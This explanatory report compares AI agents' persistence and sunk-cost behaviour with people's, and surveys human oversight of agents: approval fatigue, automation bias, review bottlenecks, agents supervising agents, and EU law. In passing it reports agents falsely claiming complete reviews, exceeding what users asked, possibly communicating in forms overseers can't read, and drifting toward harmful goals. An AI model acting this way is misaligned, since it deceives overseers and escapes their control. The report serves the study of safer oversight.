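Researchers collected 245 web searches whose results three annotators judged clearly irrelevant, so the correct response was to search again. In one condition, the context showed the model making the search. In the other, the same results appeared as outside information. Almost all the models were about 15% to 30% better at rejecting the results when they appeared as outside information. The researchers call this difference inertia bias, meaning that an agent becomes less objective about the consequences of its own earlier action.

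Another model, Qwen3-max, had written the queries in advance. Most of the models therefore stuck with a search they had not made, because it appeared in the context as their own. In the experiment with swapped photographs, people similarly gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

The two conditions also differed in form. A search call followed by results looks like the middle of a browsing session, where the usual next step is to open a page. The models may have followed that routine rather than favoured their own work. Some, such as GPT-4o, tended to open a page in either condition. A fairer test of whether models favour their own work would keep the search call in the context but attribute it to a different agent.

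As a remedy, the researchers propose having the model judge the results in a separate context that leaves out the history of the search. They built an agent that used this method to filter web pages and check the final answer. With GPT-4o, it scored 61.8% on a set of general assistant tasks, compared with 59.4% without the filter and 57.0% without the check. However, a filter that lacks the history can discard a useful page. A similar check improved scores on competition mathematics, but it also split the reasoning into small steps, so removing the history may not account for all of the gain. The researchers don't claim that inertia bias affects every kind of agent.

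### Escalation and sunk cost in people

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied a similar tendency in people called escalation of commitment, in which someone puts more resources into a failing course of action they have already committed to. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, 240 business students played an executive allocating research funds between two divisions of a company. Some chose which division to fund first, while others read that another executive had chosen. All of them then learned how the chosen division had performed and decided how much of a further $20 million to give it.

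Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $8 million to $9 million in the other groups. As in the test of inertia bias, the information about results was the same whoever had made the first choice. Staw proposed that people try to justify their earlier decisions. An agent can persist without that motive, because earlier actions in its context can make similar ones more probable. Its persistence is also easier to remove, since a developer can delete the record of an action, while a person can't choose to forget who made a decision.

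A change of decision-maker seems to help people more reliably than it helps agents. Staw and two colleagues followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and reported in 1997 that banks were more likely to recognise and write off bad loans after senior managers had left. The new managers knew about the loans but hadn't made them. Most of the newer models that took over from GPT-4o mini often kept its investments, although they hadn't made them either. The handover presented the old model's actions to the new model as its own, which doesn't happen to a new bank manager.

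Sunk cost is a narrower idea: money, time or effort that can't be recovered and so should not affect what someone does next. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment that randomly gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a discount. Those who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season, although everyone held the same ticket. In the second half, the difference was no longer clear.

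Psychologists disagree about what causes the sunk cost effect. Arkes and Ayton argued in 1999 that adults apply the rule "don't waste" too widely, since young children and animals seem less prone to the error. A model could have learned that rule from human writing. But none of the experiments on drift or inertia bias varied how much an agent had already spent, so they don't show whether agents respond to sunk costs. A test could restart an agent many times from the same half-finished job, with two histories that differ only in the amount spent.

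### Staying with a chosen goal

Molinaro, August and colleagues let players choose their own goal, whereas in the fund the researchers chose it. Their March 2026 paper, *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, compares 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 times. One of the models, Centaur, had been trained on psychology experiments to imitate human choices. Participants played apprentice alchemists who could try to brew any of six potions by adding ingredients in the right order. After a short practice, they had 144 attempts and could switch potions at any time. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes.

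| | Chose the same potion again | Correct attempts | Correct answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

Three of the models were much more persistent than people, Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as persistent, and Centaur was less so. Equally persistent players could get very different results. GPT-5 usually found one easy recipe and brewed it over and over, so it succeeded often but learned little about the other five. Since the players didn't know about the test, this was reasonable if the aim was to succeed as often as possible. People explored more recipes even though they earned nothing extra for learning them.

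Claude repeated its goal just as often, even though it nearly always failed. In at least half of its games, it never brewed a potion correctly after the practice. A two-ingredient potion has 12 possible recipes and a four-ingredient one has 24, so a player who stayed with one potion and never repeated a failed recipe would find the right one within 24 attempts. Claude must have tried the same wrong recipes many times. A long record of failures in its context may have made further failures more likely, as it did for the running total, but nobody tested this explanation. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, Claude's success rate rose to 45%, so the result also depends on the story used to present the task.

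Written reasoning affected persistence differently across models. With written reasoning, GPT-5 repeated its goal even more often (98%), Qwen3 did so less often (69%), and Gemini's rate fell to 30%, well below that of people. In the earlier runs, GPT-5 had used minimal reasoning, and the other models had not been asked to think step by step.

Molinaro and colleagues also gave the models a task that another team had used to study people's commitment to a goal they had started pursuing. Most of the models again differed from people in how long they persisted, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had biases similar to people's. So a company can't assume that an agent will give up either sooner or later than an employee with the same goal.

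### When persistence helps and when it harms

Whether an agent should continue with its current method depends on what each option would require from now on. Suppose an agent has spent 40 minutes on a software fault. Another attempt with its current method takes 20 minutes and works 30% of the time, while a different method takes 30 minutes and works 60% of the time. If the agent can repeat either method until it succeeds, the current one needs 20/0.3, or about 67 more minutes on average, and the other needs 30/0.6, or 50, so the agent should switch. The 40 minutes already spent don't affect this comparison, although what the agent learned in that time might change the estimates.

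Persistence helps most when individual results are weak evidence of whether a plan is working. A sound investment strategy will have bad quarters, and an agent that changed strategy after each one would mostly be reacting to luck. Persistence also helps when other people have reasons to distract the agent. If a fund's managers had told an agent to pursue profits, they would want it to ignore a stranger's email about emissions, just as they would want it to ignore a fraudster's.

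Persistence is harmful when an agent keeps a wrong number, a useless search or a temporary goal after the evidence has changed. A good worker keeps the goal while changing the method and correcting the facts. An agent's context contains the goal, the method and the facts as text, and past actions can outweigh the instructions. Developers train models to give standing instructions priority over other messages, but this didn't reliably prevent drift from the goal. When standing instructions directly conflicted with a user's message, Qwen3-235B followed the standing instructions more often than any other model outside the GPT family, yet it was among the most likely to adopt GPT-4o mini's drift.

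Sticking to a goal is only as valuable as the goal itself. In the simulated emergency room, the agents' instructions were to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages urging them to treat the sickest patients first counted as pressure, and critically ill patients could die while they waited. An agent that ignored those messages throughout received a drift score of zero, the best possible.

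## What the differences mean for human oversight

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each make 20 tool calls an hour, or 1,000 calls in total. If a tenth of the calls need a person's approval and each approval takes two minutes, the company needs 100 × 2 = 200 minutes of review every hour. Three people reviewing nonstop would supply only 180 minutes.

With those three reviewers, the backlog would grow by ten requests an hour. By the end of an eight-hour day, 80 would be waiting, and an agent that asked for approval then would wait about 53 minutes. The reviewers could avoid the backlog by spending 108 seconds on each request instead of 120. If the company then doubled its number of agents, the reviewers would have 54 seconds per request, and review would become less careful even though no one had decided that it should.

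### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity with AI within a year. The company measured productivity in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reads before they are added.

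At one company, the average developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
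| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Only silent approval from a human reviewer | about 50% | about 50% |

The amount of unreviewed code grew more than the shares alone show. In early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. If the number of pull requests had grown from 100 to 310 by the time the share with human review fell to 68%, about 99 had no human review, nine times as many as in early 2025.

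The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and handled the extra load by approving more changes without comment. Still, AI-written changes got about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

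The share of changes that undid an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people no longer looked for, or human comments may never have prevented many of these failures. Some faults, such as security holes and hard-to-maintain code, can also take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues therefore see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, not as proof that less human review did no harm.

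The study covers one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and developers chose when to start using them. But human review also appears to be limited in open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code with fewer human review comments per line. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without any explicit review. On these pull requests, contributors who didn't own any of the code got approval faster than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by people alone.

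### Approval fatigue

Many agents ask their user for permission to take individual actions, such as running a command. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical versions of a coding agent, one that asks five times in a session and one that asks hundreds of times. The second probably gets less oversight in practice, because by the three-hundredth request, a reviewer who has seen only harmless ones is likely to approve a harmful one without reading it.

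*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and the files on people's computers, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a mode that approves every action, because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. Some reports involved both problems. Because the reports only cover cases where something went wrong, they don't show how often prompts prevented harm.

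A long record of approvals is also ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company could see a 99% approval rate because the agent is very reliable or because the reviewer has stopped reading the requests. If the company widened the agent's permissions because of that rate, it could be giving more freedom to an agent that nobody was checking.

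### Automation bias and lost skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer" and connects approval fatigue with two other problems. The first is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The second is skill loss, which happens when people stop practising the work they supervise. A bookkeeper who only approves an agent's entries may eventually have trouble recognising a wrong one.

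The paper also describes how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often use people's approvals as a signal of success when they train or evaluate a model. A tired reviewer tends to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim, so training on those approvals could make the next model's plans more confident and easier to skim. This reasoning is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it experimentally.

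Much of the evidence behind the argument comes from older automation. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating an industrial process leaves operators to handle rare emergencies but removes the daily practice that would prepare them to do so. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians at community health centres became less likely to accept computer alerts as they received more of them, especially repeated ones, although a heavy workload alone had no clear effect. In a 1996 experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision.

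Someone who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position to these operators and clinicians, because bad requests are rare. Agents could be harder to supervise, though, because an agent can produce a fluent argument for a bad action, while a control-room alarm has a limited set of meanings. On the other hand, reviewers of most office work have time to think, which operators of a chemical plant often lack.

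The direct evidence on AI is newer and thinner. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and on average they weren't significantly faster. This shows that AI can make it harder for people to learn a skill, which is different from making experts lose one. Another often-cited experiment found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but approving an agent's actions is not much like writing an essay.

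Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user is expected to authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but that doesn't show people will fail to adapt. Nobody has yet followed a group of reviewers for a few years to see whether they get better or worse at catching agents' mistakes.

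### The right number from the wrong flies

Fieldwork gives a better sense of what reviewers have to notice. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents can do its ordinary work. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The correct method was to average each fly's speed and then average those results across the group.

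The agent used a single fly to represent the whole set. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a different set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The laboratory uses one programming language that counts from zero and another that counts from one. If an agent doesn't adjust for this when it moves data between them, it attaches every label to the wrong video frame, but the code still runs and the graph looks plausible. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, used a quick check that a reviewer who knew nothing about flies would not have known to make. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if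 the two lines on the graph don't, something has gone wrong.

Passi and Singh argue that people can step in effectively only if they know enough about an agent, can see what it is doing and have some control over it. They also think a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent. Fieldwork in one laboratory can't show how often such failures happen. It also doesn't give fully independent support to the argument about degraded oversight, because Passi helped write both papers.

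### Checks made for people and checks made for agents

Employers already check people's work through interviews, references, progress reports and on-site managers. These checks rely on assumptions that usually hold for people but often don't for agents.

| What is different about agents | Check made for people | Check that fits agents better | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same task can succeed once and fail the next time | One interview or work sample | Repeated trials | Repeated runs have exposed failures that a single run missed |
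| Self-ratings and reports often don't match actions | Asking the worker | Records of actions | Logs have exposed false claims of complete reviews |
| Errors in the context can lead to more errors | Pointing out the mistake and letting the worker continue | A fresh context without the errors | Shorter or cleaner contexts helped in simple tasks |
| A new model changes every copy at once | A track record built up over years | Retesting after each update | Updates have changed behaviour, but the value of routine retesting is unproven |
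| Actions come faster than people can review them | A manager who notices problems and steps in | Limits on irreversible actions | Experiments on permission rules have begun |
| Irrelevant details can sway a choice | Asking for reasons | Rerunning the choice with one detail changed | Changes of order and wording have exposed such effects |

**Repeated trials.** A few successes prove less than they seem to. If an agent succeeds *n* times in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as

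1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

at the usual 95% level of confidence. That is 45% after five successes, 14% after 20 and 1% after 300. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work.

Biologists writing test prompts for an agent disagreed about how much of the method to explain. A detailed prompt might supply much of the reasoning the agent would otherwise have to do itself, so its success would be weak evidence of how well it would do for a colleague who wrote two lines. A company should therefore test an agent with the kind of requests its staff actually write, and run each request more than once.

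**Action records.** A complete log is useful only if someone has time to read it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two American cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words, which would take a person about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Software can do the dull checks, such as comparing the files an agent claims to have read with the files it opened, and leave the discrepancies to people. Passi and Singh also suggest letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. There are good reasons for such a feature in their fieldwork, but they didn't test one.

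When an employee makes a mistake, a manager usually explains it and lets them carry on. An agent that carries on still has the mistake in its context. A manager can instead restart the agent from the last point known to be correct, with a short note of the goal and the facts someone has checked. The note shouldn't include the full history, because some newer models continued an older model's bad investments when they took over its record. This evidence comes from simpler tasks, so applying it to long office jobs is a reasonable guess. A note that is too short could also leave out something the agent needs.

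**Retesting.** If the supplier replaces an agent's model, any trust the agent earned by handling 10,000 refunds well rests on a system the company no longer uses. Rerunning a saved set of test cases, including past failures, would show what has changed. When a test reveals a problem, Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang of the five-part model) recommend finding its source before choosing a remedy. A filter on the outputs, for example, may hide a problem in the network without removing it. Their diagnostic framework is a way of thinking about the problem and comes with no data on how well it works.

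If all 50 agents in the opening example had the same fault, they would already have made 250 calls by the time a manager noticed it 15 minutes later. Limits on irreversible actions work even when nobody is paying attention. For example, a company could let agents draft payments but not send them, or make deleted files recoverable for 30 days.

They can also make human review more careful. If only ten of the 100 hourly requests concern something the company couldn't undo, reviewers could check just those ten, spend ten minutes on each, and need 100 minutes an hour, half the original amount.

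It's hard to decide in advance which actions matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds a trade-off between fatigue and security in the ways agents ask for approval. Letting users always allow a type of action reduces the number of prompts but expands the agent's permissions in a way that is easy to miss. Asking only about risky actions could limit fatigue while preserving security, but no product had adopted that method when the paper appeared in May.

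By August, coding agents on the market combined reusable permission rules with automated review, according to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). The paper cites findings that a permission given in advance may not suit a later situation, and that automated systems missed some excessive actions when the instructions were ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can also stay within its permissions and still do far more than the user asked. Someone who requests a small repair and gets a rewritten program will need to review the result regardless of the permission rules.

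### Checking the reviewers

Companies can test reviewers as well as agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A reviewer who misses four of ten planted errors probably misses many real ones too, whatever their approval rate.

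Another suggestion is that reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the agent's, so that its answer can't anchor theirs. They could also review a finished batch of related actions instead of one action at a time, take regular breaks, and sometimes do the work without AI. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. They also warn that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance rather than to improve oversight.

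Bodkin and colleagues propose a different test for people who build AI with AI. An independent auditor would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on that work until they could. The questions would cover how the system works and why they built it that way, but not the causes of a model's behaviour, which nobody fully understands.

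If a share *f* of the work would fail such an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits are enough for a 99% chance. At 5%, the company would need 90. A fairly small number of audits could therefore detect a general loss of understanding but would often miss an isolated case. The proposal is also untested, and an engineer who understands a system well could still overlook a fault in it.

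### Telling agents from people

A company that wants to know how much review its staff do has to count their reviews separately from those by software. Automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records that He and colleagues collected and about half of the comments. If the researchers hadn't separated the two, they could have mistaken the rise in automated review for more work by people.

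They looked for telltale account names, machine-generated labels, activity confined to one project and repetitive text, and they settled borderline cases by hand. This method suits a company's own records, where there is usually no reason to disguise an automated account as a person's. Giving every agent its own labelled account from the start is even simpler.

A website on the open internet has to judge from behaviour whether a visitor is a person or an AI agent. Zhang, Yan and colleagues intended their five-part model partly for this purpose, and some of the measured differences could help. For example, in the comparison of everyday computer tasks, agents typed without interruption more than people did and corrected themselves less.

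A detector based on such habits could still wrongly flag many people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 visitors are agents, and that a detector catches 90% of agents but also flags 5% of people. It would flag 45 agents and about 48 people, so slightly more than half of those flagged would be human. Blind participants in the same comparison took far more actions than sighted ones, so a detector trained mostly on sighted users might mistake them for agents. The detector would also need retesting whenever a popular model changed.

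Survey researchers have less behaviour to go on, because they may receive only a page of answers. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood reported that an AI respondent he had built passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the simple questions that researchers use to remove careless or automated participants. Researchers may learn more from the full set of responses than from any single one, because copies of a model often vary less than people do. If a thousand responses show suspiciously little disagreement, many may have come from agents, although the researcher wouldn't know which. It is harder still to tell agents' answers from people's when people use AI to polish their own.

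### Agents that supervise agents

If people can't carefully review 100 requests an hour, software might be able to. Zhang, Yan and colleagues propose that agents supervise other agents, since only an agent can work at an agent's speed. Unlike a person, a supervising agent also doesn't get bored after reviewing hundreds of harmless requests.

Software developers already use AI for some of their code review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of the developers had never used AI for review, and 79% used it to understand changes or guide their own reading. Between 13% and 23%, depending on the type of use, let it write review comments without a person involved. Interviews suggest that developers turned to AI because they had too much to review. Most still made the final judgement themselves, since 89% checked whether the AI's comments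 on the changes they were reviewing were valid.

The main objection is that the supervising agent may make the same errors as the agent it checks, since different models often give the same wrong answer. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10 of every 100 jobs and a supervising agent catches 80% of them. Two mistakes get through. But if half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the supervising agent misses all five of those and one of the other five, so six get through. A company that assumed the two agents' errors were independent would expect only a third as many mistakes to get through.

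Using a different model as the supervisor should help, though how much it helps depends on which two models are paired. For some errors, an ordinary program is a better supervisor than any model. A program that adds up an invoice won't make a language model's mistakes, but it can't judge whether the invoice is for something the company needed.

Supervision also gets harder when several agents work together. One agent may fail to pass on information another needs without either agent's output looking wrong by itself. Zhang and colleagues add in their framework that agents may come to communicate in compressed forms that people can't easily read, which would make monitoring their individual outputs less useful.

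The company that doubled its output is probably the best real example of automated supervision so far, since AI reviewed about 84% of its changes. The share of changes it later undid stayed stable, which is mildly encouraging but doesn't show how many faults the AI reviewers caught or how many a person would have caught in their place. A company could find out by having people carefully review a random sample of the work the AI had approved.

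### What managers can do with agents but not with people

In some ways, agents are much easier to supervise than people. A company can log everything an agent reads and rerun a puzzling decision from the same context, but it can't do either with an employee.

A manager can also stop every copy of an agent at once and withdraw its access to the company's accounts. Before the agent deals with customers, the company can test it at little cost on hundreds of invented cases, including very unpleasant ones, which is more testing than most job applicants would accept.

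These advantages depend on preparation. A company can't rerun a decision if it didn't save the context, and a website or a price may have changed in the meantime. Stopping an agent doesn't bring back money it has already sent. Passi and Singh similarly point out that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They find that builders of the agents they observed tended to provide ways to intervene but neglect the information people need to use them well.

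Agents are easier to investigate than people once someone knows where to look, but harder to monitor until then. A company that has logs, saved contexts and spending limits but too few reviewers is better off than one where a tired person approves every command.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page and the summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) set out what the overseers must be able to do:

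- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a button or something similar

For most systems, the article doesn't specify how many people oversight requires. But for certain systems that identify people from biometric data at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exemptions for areas such as policing and border control.

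These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed most of the high-risk obligations, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by European safety rules.

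Even then, Article 14 won't cover many agents. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants probably would be, but one that orders printer paper probably wouldn't. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight a poor fit for systems designed to work largely without people.

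An overseer needs time to do what Article 14 lists. Being aware of automation bias doesn't necessarily protect anyone from it, and a person can have the power to override a decision without having the time to read it. Passi and Singh worry that such a person becomes a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. Article 14 sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. If an agent ranked 100 job applicants an hour, its overseer would have 36 seconds for each, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight.
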